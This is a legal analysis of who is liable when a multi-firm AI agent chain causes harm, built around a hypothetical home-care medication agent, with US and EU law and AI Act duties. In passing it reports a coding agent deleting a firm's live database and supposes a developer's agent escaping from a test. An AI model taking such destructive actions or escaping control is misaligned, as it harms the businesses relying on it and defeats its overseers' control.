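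The system provider's best defence is that the customer declined an optional safety feature. New York's highest court accepted a similar defence in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), where a bus reversed into a woman at a bus yard after the bus company had chosen not to buy a reversing alarm. The court would excuse the manufacturer if the buyer knew the product well, knew that the feature was available, and could weigh the risk of going without it. The product also had to be reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses. The home-care company knew about pharmacist approval, but it could not weigh the risk properly because it did not know that the model could change.

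The gateway's operator is the supplier most likely to count as a substantial participant, because the gateway selected the model that would handle the order, and selecting a component is one of the examples in comment e. The operator would reply that the comment is about designing a product, whereas the gateway applied the same preset rules to every customer. The patient could also argue that the gateway was defective because it did not signal that it had switched models. Under either argument, the patient would have to overcome the objection that routing requests is a service rather than a product.

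The case against the memory vendor depends on the cause of the delay. If a malfunction made the service slower than its specifications allowed, the service was defective in the first sense. If the delay was within the documented limits, the patient would need to show that the design was unreasonable, for instance because adding a date to each record would have cost almost nothing. The vendor warned about old records only in its terms, which the patient never saw. That warning may still be enough, because the California Supreme Court held in *Webb* that a supplier can meet its duty by warning the buyer adequately, if it reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on.

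The backup model's provider has the strongest defence of the three. Its model was weaker than the usual one, but courts do not normally call a product defective just because a better and more expensive one exists. The provider sold general access through a gateway and had no part in designing the ordering agent, so it was less involved than Google allegedly was in *Garcia*. Its defence would be weaker if it had trained a special version for medicine orders or helped the system provider design the agent.

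Strict product liability would probably not apply to the home-care company, because it provides care rather than selling software. The patient would have to sue it for negligence.

### When software chooses the parts

Srinivasan argues that AI agents undermine the component parts doctrine, which assumes static parts that somebody has picked in advance, as a carmaker picks the seats for a car. An agent may choose its tools and helpers only after a user gives it a task. When one company's agent hands work to other companies' agents, a court would have to decide whether the first company "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified.

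Strict liability traditionally covers a product that reaches its user without substantial change after the seller sells it. This rule is also difficult to apply to an agent that adds new components while it works, because the agent seems to change all the time.

One answer is Hilbert's argument about layers of human choices, which also covers the agent that does the choosing. The argument shows that there are people to hold responsible, but not that any of them is an assembler in the legal sense. Hilbert also accepts that unforeseeability can reduce an actor's responsibility, which may well apply to a combination that no one has seen before.

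A better reply is that the ability to choose is part of the first agent's design. Its developer decides whether it may call any agent it finds or only those on an approved list, what it must check first, and whether a person must confirm the choice. These decisions are in place when the agent is sold, so a court can judge them with the ordinary design tests. The later changes are then part of how the developer intended the product to work. *DeVries* offers some support, because a manufacturer may have to warn about a type of part that its product needs even if it doesn't know who will make the part.

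This reply works well only against the developer of the first agent. A supplier that an agent picked seconds ago, for a customer the supplier has never heard of, can hardly have participated in the integration, so the doctrine protects it unless its component was itself defective. Choosing components at run time therefore tends to concentrate liability on the firm that built the choosing agent.

The home-care case is less extreme. The gateway switched models at run time, but people had written the rules for switching and selected the backup models. The objection would matter more if the agent had searched an open directory for an ordering tool and found one that nobody at the firms had approved.

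### Businesses that lose only money

Many victims of faulty agents will be businesses that lose only revenue, customers or time. The economic loss rule generally prevents them from suing under product liability law if the product hasn't injured anyone or damaged property other than itself.

The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines for repair costs and lost income after the turbines malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that a disappointed buyer can negotiate a warranty or a lower price, whereas an injured person usually had no such chance. *East River* was a maritime case, but most states have a similar rule for products.

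To apply the economic loss rule, a court must decide what counts as part of the product. Damage to one part of an integrated product normally counts as damage to the product itself. But in *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a net and a small boat that the first owner had added to a fishing vessel were other property, so their loss was recoverable when the vessel sank. By analogy, customer records that a business adds to an agent might be other property if the agent destroys them, though courts disagree on whether data count as property.

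The analogy could matter in a case like the PocketOS deletion. The car rental firms lost bookings and working time, and their contracts were with PocketOS. If they sued Railway or Cursor in tort, the defendant would probably object that nobody was hurt and nothing physical was damaged.

Calling the component a service would not necessarily help claimants who have lost only money, because some states also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that businesses near a Los Angeles-area gas leak could not recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. California does make exceptions, for instance where the defendant's work was meant to benefit the particular claimant. Florida has confined its limit on such claims, known as the economic loss rule, to product liability since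 2013. A supplier there that insists its component is a service may therefore give up one of its best defences against a business customer.

The home-care company would face the same obstacle if it lost clients because of the wrong order. It could try to recover the lost income from the system provider under their contract, but it has no contract with the gateway or the memory vendor. The patient can claim medical costs and lost wages from any firm liable for the injury, because those losses follow from physical harm.

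## Whom does the EU's new product liability law hold liable?

The patient in the home-care case would have an easier claim in the EU than in the US, at least against the firm that assembled the agent. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable to people injured by their defective products, and it counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

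The directive covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products are still governed by a 1985 directive, whose definition of a product does not mention software. If the home-care company had been using its agent since 2025, the patient might have to rely on the old law. The rest of this section assumes that the agent and all its components are new enough for the new directive to apply.

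### Products, components and services

Four definitions determine which firms in a chain the directive covers:

- A *product* is any movable thing. The term also includes electricity, raw materials, software and the digital files that control machines such as 3D printers.
- A *component* is anything, tangible or not, that forms part of a product or connects to it.
- A *related service* is a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. It counts as a component.
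- *Manufacturer's control* covers components that the product's maker adds, or that it allows someone else to add or supply. A maker also keeps control of its product for as long as it can update it.

Courts will also consult the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text as it stood shortly before signature, count software as a product even if customers reach it only through the cloud. A memory vendor therefore can't escape liability by calling its hosted software a service, as it might in the US.

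The directive does not apply to services as such, except for related services. One example in the recitals is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Internet access is not a related service, because the product's maker does not control it.

A maker consents to another firm's component if, for example, it presents the component as part of its own product. It does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others.

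### Where each firm fits

| Firm | Likely position | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| System provider | Manufacturer of the agent | Hardly any |
| Memory vendor | Maker of a component | Whether a wrong record is a defect in its service |
| Gateway | Maker of a component | Whether it merely carries traffic, as an internet provider does |
| Backup model's provider | Maker of a component | Whether the system provider consented to this model |
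| Tool provider | Maker of a component | Whether there was anything wrong with its interface |
| Home-care company | User, so not liable under the directive | Whether it rebranded or modified the agent |

The memory service looks like a related service, since the agent cannot renew an order without the patient's record. So does the gateway, because the agent reaches every model through it. The system provider chose this gateway, and the gateway picks the model, which weakens any comparison its operator might make to an internet provider. A gateway that only logged requests would be a weaker candidate for a related service, because the agent could run without it, but as hosted software it could still be a component.

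Whether a component counts as "software" or a "related service" may therefore make little difference to the patient. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill with its official memorandum, describes a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. The carmaker and the service provider are both liable if the carmaker agreed to the connection and the service caused a defect.

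The backup model is a harder case. If the system provider approved a list of backup models, it consented to them. If it let the gateway route requests to any model, it could argue that failing to prohibit this one was not consent. A court might reply that the provider sold the agent as a complete system. Even without the system provider's consent, the patient could sue the model's provider, because the recitals allow a claim against a component's maker if the component is itself a product.

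The home-care company would count as a manufacturer if it presented itself as the agent's maker by putting its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises this risk for businesses that sell agents under their own brand. A firm that develops an agent for its own use is also a manufacturer.

A firm is also liable if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules don't define "substantial", the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also increase the risk or change its nature. Turning off pharmacist approval increased the risk, but the manual offered that option, so the system provider had presumably assessed it. The company would be more likely to be liable if it had rewritten the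 agent's instructions so that the agent also adjusted doses.

### Is an outdated record a defect?

Information is not a product, and the recitals exclude the content of media files and e-books. The memory vendor could argue that a medication record is information in the same sense. But traffic data is information too, and the recitals treat its supply as a related service. The two passages are compatible if a vendor answers for how its service works but not for what its customers store in it. On that reading, the result depends on why the record was wrong:

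| What happened | Is the memory service defective? |
|---|---|
| A care worker entered the wrong medicine, and the service stored it correctly | No |
| The service held the new record but returned the old one | Probably |
| The service returned another patient's record | Almost certainly |
| The service updates records with a documented delay and does not show their age | Arguable |

The home-care case is closest to the last row. The German example doesn't settle it, because it concerns a service that stops working, whereas the memory service kept working and supplied old data.

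The patient can avoid much of this argument by focusing on the agent. Whatever the record's legal status, the agent ordered the old medicine despite the newer care note.

### When is the whole agent defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. The system provider therefore can't defend the agent by showing that the memory service and the backup model were each acceptable alone.

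Courts must also consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The system provider could foresee that customers would turn off pharmacist approval, because it gave them the setting. The needs of the intended users also matter, and the agent's users order medicines for people who are ill.

Warnings protect suppliers less than they do in the US. According to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A court would still consider the memory vendor's notice that records can lag when deciding whether the product is defective, but the notice alone would not rule out liability.

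A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This addresses much of the worry about responsibility gaps, at least for people with physical injuries. The patient would have to prove that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone could have predicted the model's mistake.

The patient would find it harder to hold the suppliers liable. A component's maker is liable only if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The backup model is not defective just because a better model exists. The gateway's unannounced switch is easier to criticise as an unsafe design, although the operator would say that customers had agreed to it. If neither component is defective, the system provider is liable for the defective combination and the suppliers are not, much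 as under the US component parts doctrine.

### Finding a defendant in the EU

Only a natural person can claim for their own damage, and the patient can do so without having bought the agent. A party that takes over the patient's rights, such as an insurer that has paid the medical bills, can also sue where the law or a contract allows it.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue it and also the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the victim can sue a fulfilment service provider, a firm that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. Failing that, a distributor is liable if it does not name a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same applies to some online marketplaces that give consumers the impression that they supply the product themselves.

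This system suits shipped goods better than online software. A US firm that sells access to a model directly to European customers may have no separate importer, and nobody stores or packages the model. The patient might then have to sue either the US firm or a system provider in the EU. If the system provider were also abroad and sold directly, there might be nobody in the EU to sue under the directive. Member states can choose whether to set up compensation schemes for victims in this position.

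### Compensable damage

The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers property damage and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions that matter mainly to businesses. The patient's medical costs and lost income would qualify, as in the US. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

The new law may not cap total liability. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) says that Germany's current €85 million limit on product liability will disappear. Removing the limit would not affect one patient's claim for €900,000, but it could matter if the same faulty agent injured thousands of people.

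### Getting the evidence

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The records needed to do this are on other firms' computers, but a court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters if the evidence is thousands of lines of logs.

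These duties apply to parties in the case and to evidence at their disposal. The recitals leave disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the system provider, they may get its records but not the gateway's internal logs. This gives victims a reason to sue several firms, even if one could pay the whole loss.

### When courts presume a defect or its effect

The patient may be able to rely on a presumption, which means that the court accepts a fact unless the defendant disproves it:

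| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | In the home-care case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective | The system provider withholds its record of the order |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | The agent lacked legally required logging |
| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective | Possible, but the system provider would say that the software ran as designed |
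| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | A patient who takes the wrong medicine falls ill |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The patient cannot explain why the model missed the note |

The second presumption connects the directive to the AI Act. A product is presumed defective if it breaches a safety requirement in the AI Act or another EU law, but only if that requirement aims to prevent the kind of damage that happened. Michot and Kristensen describe the presumption without this condition. A missing document would not help the patient unless the duty to produce it was meant to prevent that kind of damage.

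The last presumption is the most useful for complex AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty. The patient would not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes proof hard. Showing likelihood is also easier than showing the high degree of probability that many national laws require.

A presumption may still do little to show which component was defective. It could help the patient show that the agent was defective, but to claim against the memory vendor, the patient would also need a basis for thinking that the vendor's service was defective. The defendant can rebut every presumption, and a supplier with good logs will be better able to do so.

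### The firms' defences

A manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, or if the law required the feature that made it defective. It can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. But that defence fails if the cause was software, a related service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Since the system provider chose the memory service and the gateway, it probably can't rely on the argument that the agent was safe when it was released.

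Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the firm itself knew. If the firm keeps control of the product, later knowledge counts too. The system provider would struggle to use this defence, because its suppliers had told it about slow records and it could have tested the backup model.

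The best defence for suppliers applies only to component makers, who are not liable if the defect in the finished product comes from that product's design or from instructions its maker gave them. The memory vendor could argue that the system provider built an agent that trusted undated records. If the system provider wrote the backup list, the gateway's operator could argue that it followed those instructions. It would have a weaker case if it had chosen the cheaper model itself and given no notice.

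The system provider can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the home-care company for turning off approval. If a product is defective, another party's contribution to the damage does not lower the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A court could reduce the award if the patient had been careless, but nothing in the case suggests that. The result could be different in New York, where *Scarangella* lets a manufacturer argue that an informed buyer declined a safety feature.

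### Who pays, and who can recover

If several firms are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the patient could collect the full €900,000 from the system provider alone. National rules on causation would determine whether the gateway's operator owed the full amount or only the €600,000 in damage that its switch added.

Under national law, a firm that pays can then claim contribution, which EU law calls recourse. The Bundestag bill makes each firm's share depend mainly on how far it caused the damage.

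No contract can limit the patient's rights, including through disclaimers in a supplier's terms. Firms can still agree among themselves who will bear the loss. The directive specifically upholds a manufacturer's agreement to waive recourse against a small firm or microenterprise whose software it builds into its product. The supplier must have been that small when it released the software, counting its partner and linked companies. If the memory vendor were a start-up with such a waiver, the patient could still sue it, but the system provider could not recover from it any compensation the provider had paid.

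The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable firm. The last condition helps the patient in a long chain, because they may take years to learn that a gateway was involved. The right to sue generally expires 10 years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

### Updates, learning and free software

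A hosted component can change every week, so by the time it causes harm it may differ greatly from the version first released. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that later updates introduce, including updates that it allows another firm to supply. If a new model version changed the wording that the agent's safety check relied on, the system provider could be liable even though it had changed nothing. The model's provider could argue that its update worked well and that the fragile check was part of the agent's design.

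A manufacturer can be liable if a product still under its control becomes unsafe because the manufacturer did not supply a necessary update, although the directive does not itself require firms to issue updates. The manufacturer may have a defence if the owner fails to install an available safety update.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. If learning changes an AI system enough to be a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a product released at that moment, and a new 10-year period begins. It is less clear whether this applies to an agent whose model stays the same while its memory grows. The stored notes are information, but they can change the agent's behaviour as much as an update could.

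The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or demands personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

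Suppose the system provider used a volunteer-run gateway and an attacker planted code in it, as happened to the company behind LiteLLM. If the weakness made the agent defective, the attacker's involvement would not reduce the system provider's liability to an injured patient. The provider would probably have nobody solvent to recover the compensation from.

### A business that loses data or profits

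The directive would do almost nothing for PocketOS, the firm whose live database a coding agent deleted. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and PocketOS is a company. The directive also does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, such as PocketOS's customer records, or pure economic loss, such as lost revenue on its own. The same limits would apply to the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS.

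Self-employed people can recover slightly more. Suppose a faulty agent ruins a freelance designer's laptop and deletes the files on it, and the designer uses both for work and family life. The designer can claim for the laptop, because the law excludes property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes. The designer cannot claim for the files, because they are used partly for work. Even for private data, the owner may recover nothing if a backup can restore them at no cost.

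These exclusions depend on the type of loss, not its cause. Michot and Kristensen point out that people can still claim if corrupted mixed-use data leads to physical injury, for example through a medical device. The exclusions also affect consumers. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and the directive does not cover lost money.

The home-care company could not use the directive to recover the income it lost when clients left. If it compensated the patient, it might be able to take over the patient's claim against the system provider where national law allows, but that claim would cover only the patient's loss.

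Some national laws give business claimants more protection. French law currently lets companies bring product liability claims and covers goods for professional use, but it is uncertain whether that will survive. Germany's general negligence law also protects property used professionally. Michot and Kristensen thought it unsettled whether victims could still use it alongside the new rules. According to the Bundestag memorandum, they can, which fits the directive's exception for claims based on grounds other than a defect.

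### Which countries are ready?

The directive does not apply directly to disputes between a patient and a firm, so the patient depends on national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that three countries had finished writing the directive into national law. Germany has since done the same. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, dated the Bundestag's vote to 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that the law had passed that week. The German law applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

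| Last reported stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

All of these entries except Germany's date from late summer, so some drafts may have become law since. France took more than ten years to adopt the 1985 directive. Michot and Kristensen expect another long delay, during which French courts would probably interpret existing law in light of the new directive. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also apply the new rules.

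### How national laws differ

Member states generally can't set stricter or more lenient rules than the directive's, but it leaves them some choices, including whether to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025), a tracker last updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that keep it. Finland's draft omits it, which would favour victims of AI failures that nobody understood in advance.

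The rules on proof may also differ between member states. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test of excessive difficulties. They doubt that the directive permits this, and expect victims to sue where the presumptions are easiest to use. On disclosure, Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented.

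Denmark also proposes to make distributors liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The German and Slovak drafts leave out the special rule on waivers for small software firms. According to Freeman and colleagues, the German government thought ordinary contract law was enough.

The German bill also excludes injuries that result from using an authorised medicine, because a separate law covers the liability of drug companies. Read literally, this exception could prevent the home-care patient from suing the system provider under the new law, even though the medicine was wrong for the patient but not defective. The Bundestag memorandum describes the exception as one for medicines, and the directive preserves victims' rights under such special systems without exempting software makers. If the clause survived in the final law, a court would have good reason to read it narrowly.

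### What remains for national law

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people who claim that somebody was careless with an AI system. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did or failed to do.

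Its withdrawal matters most for deployers. The patient's claim against the home-care company for turning off approval, the last human check, is based on fault, so national law determines what the patient must prove and which records the company must hand over. The patient could therefore benefit from a presumption against the system provider but not against the home-care company. National law, together with other EU rules, also governs most claims about discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss.

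The European Parliament debated the gap in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want new liability legislation, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. However, regulatory duties do not by themselves compensate people who are injured.

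*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also raises the problem of harm during testing, before a product is on sale. A developer whose agent escapes from a test might avoid liability under the new directive by proving that it had not placed the agent on the EU market or put it into service there. Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

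## What does the EU AI Act require along the chain?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for firms that supply or use AI in the EU. National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties for most AI systems, and the European Commission enforces them for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, through its AI Office. The home-care patient could complain to an authority, which could investigate and fine a firm, but the patient would receive none of the fine, and the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

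A regulator can still hold firms accountable in Bovens's sense, because it can demand explanations, judge them and impose consequences. In November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A firm's duties depend on its role in the chain and on whether the AI system is *high-risk*, meaning that it falls in a category subject to the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

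### The Act's roles

The main definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, are these:

- A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A firm that builds a system for its own use is also a provider.
- A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.
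- An *importer* brings a non-EU firm's system onto the EU market, and a *distributor* is any other firm in the supply chain that makes a system available there.

In the home-care case, the company is a deployer, the system provider is the provider of an AI system, and the firms behind the usual and backup models are providers of general-purpose models. The Act applies to the memory vendor, the gateway and the tool provider mainly through Article 25, as suppliers to another firm's high-risk system. It gives them no role of their own, and they are probably not distributors, because they pass on text or access to a model rather than a complete AI system. A memory service that used a model to select notes might itself be an AI system, but this would add few duties unless the service were high-risk.

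The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* places agents under the existing rules for general-purpose models and AI systems, not in a separate category. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act rests on three assumptions: that people can define a system's boundaries when they deploy it, that the system's risks then stay fairly stable, and that each firm's role is clear. All three are less reliable for an agent that finds new tools or takes on new tasks. The Commission is right that the Act's definitions cover agents, but the Act can cover an agent and still impose very few duties.

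### High-risk systems and the new dates

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law covers and an outside body must assess. Or it may have a use that the Act lists under one of eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure.

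General-purpose agents are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them:

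| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a listed use |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

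### How another firm becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a firm that did not build an AI system can become its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the amended text, gives three routes:

1. *Rebranding.* The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can still allocate the duties differently.
2. *Substantial modification.* It makes a major change to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
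3. *New purpose.* It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by putting an existing system to a new purpose, even if it makes no technical change. In an example from *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a company sends job descriptions and CVs to a general-purpose system and asks it for a ranked shortlist. This use makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool.

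The new provider takes on all the duties in Article 16. It must manage risks, govern the data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also make sure the system is accurate and robust enough, and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets these requirements.

### What the first provider must hand over

Once another firm takes over, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with its successor. The 2024 text required it to supply "necessary information" and "reasonably expected technical access" without much further detail. The Omnibus added three specific duties. Where relevant, the original provider must:

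- hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance;
- disclose known limitations and failure modes; and
- give targeted technical access, including for testing.

This is an improvement for the new provider, but the duty to disclose covers only *known* failure modes. In the home-care case, the system provider knew that records could lag, but it had never tested the memory service together with the backup model, so it knew of no failure in the combination to report.

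The original provider can also opt out by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. It then owes the new provider neither documents nor cooperation. The 2024 text included this opt-out but mentioned only the documents.

Schnurr asks where such a restriction has to appear, and whether the original provider must back it up with technical safeguards. Both details matter. A careful customer who sees a prominent warning can choose another system, but a sentence deep in the terms of service mostly protects the supplier.

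### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added the word "model", so the requirement clearly covers model providers. Memory vendors and gateways come under "services" or "components".

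Suppliers that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they offer a general-purpose model. A volunteer-run gateway offered under such a licence would therefore not have to sign an agreement. Intellectual property and trade secrets remain legally protected when the original provider gives information to a new one.

The Act leaves the content of these agreements open. A companion report, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), suggests that suppliers might disclose typical performance and how much it varies, events that make it worse, known faults, the tests they ran and any later updates. For example, the memory vendor could state how far records lag, and the gateway provider could list the backup models and when the gateway uses them.

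Schnurr also distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that it gives on request. Only unprompted information would have helped the home-care patient, because the system provider didn't know about the switch and so could not have asked about it. If the gateway had sent a notice with each switch, the application could have held the order.

Schnurr proposes that suppliers disclose secrets they won't show their customers to a trusted third party or a regulator. Article 25 does not yet provide for either, since it describes help given to the high-risk system's provider. A contract could set up the third-party check, but Schnurr thinks disclosing secrets to a regulator would need official guidance.

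After a serious incident, the provider has to inform the authorities and investigate. The Act places no equivalent duty on the provider's suppliers to help, so their cooperation depends on their agreement with the provider. Similarly, the Act requires the provider to keep only the logs under its control.

### What model providers must tell system builders

Article 53 sets the main duty along the chain that already applies, whether or not the final system is high-risk. The provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their AI systems, and must keep it up to date. The documentation must help those firms understand what the model can and can't do. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act associates with the most capable models and with large-scale effects.

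The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The documentation is general because the model provider writes it for every customer. It might cover how much text the backup model can process and what kinds of task the model suits, but it need not include how often the model misses a contradiction between a medication record and a care note. Schnurr considers the standard documentation form for models a natural starting point for the agreements under Article 25, but expects high-risk systems to need more.

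Letting a gateway choose the model creates another difficulty, because Article 53 is written as if a firm knows which model it intends to use. In the home-care case, the system provider can ask for the backup model's documentation only if it learns from the gateway which model that is.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, which a voluntary code of practice spells out. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how signatories must test these models with tools attached and consider whether the models might fail to coordinate with other AI systems. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are very different from one patient getting the wrong medicine. They are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

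### What deployers must do

Article 26 sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems. The main ones are to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the training, competence and authority for it;
- see that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may be dangerous; and
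- report serious incidents, starting with the provider.

The duty on input data shows how a chain can split a task between companies. A medication record is input data because the agent bases its output on it. The home-care company controls what its staff enter, but the memory vendor controls which version the agent receives. If the agent were high-risk, the company could keep perfect records and the agent could still receive an old one.

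The system provider's manual let customers turn off pharmacist approval, so turning it off would not have breached the duty to follow instructions. The separate duty to assign human oversight would have been harder to meet with nobody checking repeat orders.

### Can authorities fine a firm for breaking Article 25?

A breach of Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the AI value chain, probably does not carry a fine in every case. In the 2024 text, Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of listed duties of providers, importers, distributors or deployers. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Article 25 is not among the articles listed.

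An authority can fine a firm that has become the provider through Article 25, because that firm now has the duties in Article 16, which is on the list of provisions that carry fines. Whether it can penalise an original provider that withholds documents, or a supplier that refuses to sign an agreement, is much less certain. Member states can set other penalties for infringements by "operators", a term that covers only providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A memory vendor is normally none of these.

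Unless the Omnibus extended the list, the provider of the high-risk system faces most of the pressure. An authority can fine the provider for incomplete documentation even if a supplier holds the missing information.

### The medicine agent as a scheduling aid

As first described, the home-care agent renews existing orders and doesn't decide what anyone should take. Renewing orders is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, and software that only handles repeat orders is probably not a medical device either.

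The agent is not high-risk as a "safety component", even though its failure made somebody ill. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus narrowed this term. A system that serves only efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies, but one whose malfunction would endanger health still does. Even then, a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that needs an outside assessment, such as certain machines or medical devices, or if it helps keep critical infrastructure such as transport safe, and the agent meets neither condition.

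So the agent is probably not high-risk, and few duties apply. The model providers must document their models, and the Act's transparency rules and bans on harmful manipulation apply where relevant. Schnurr adds that under general EU market surveillance law, a system provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system is not high-risk. The provider doesn't have to monitor the system for such dangers.

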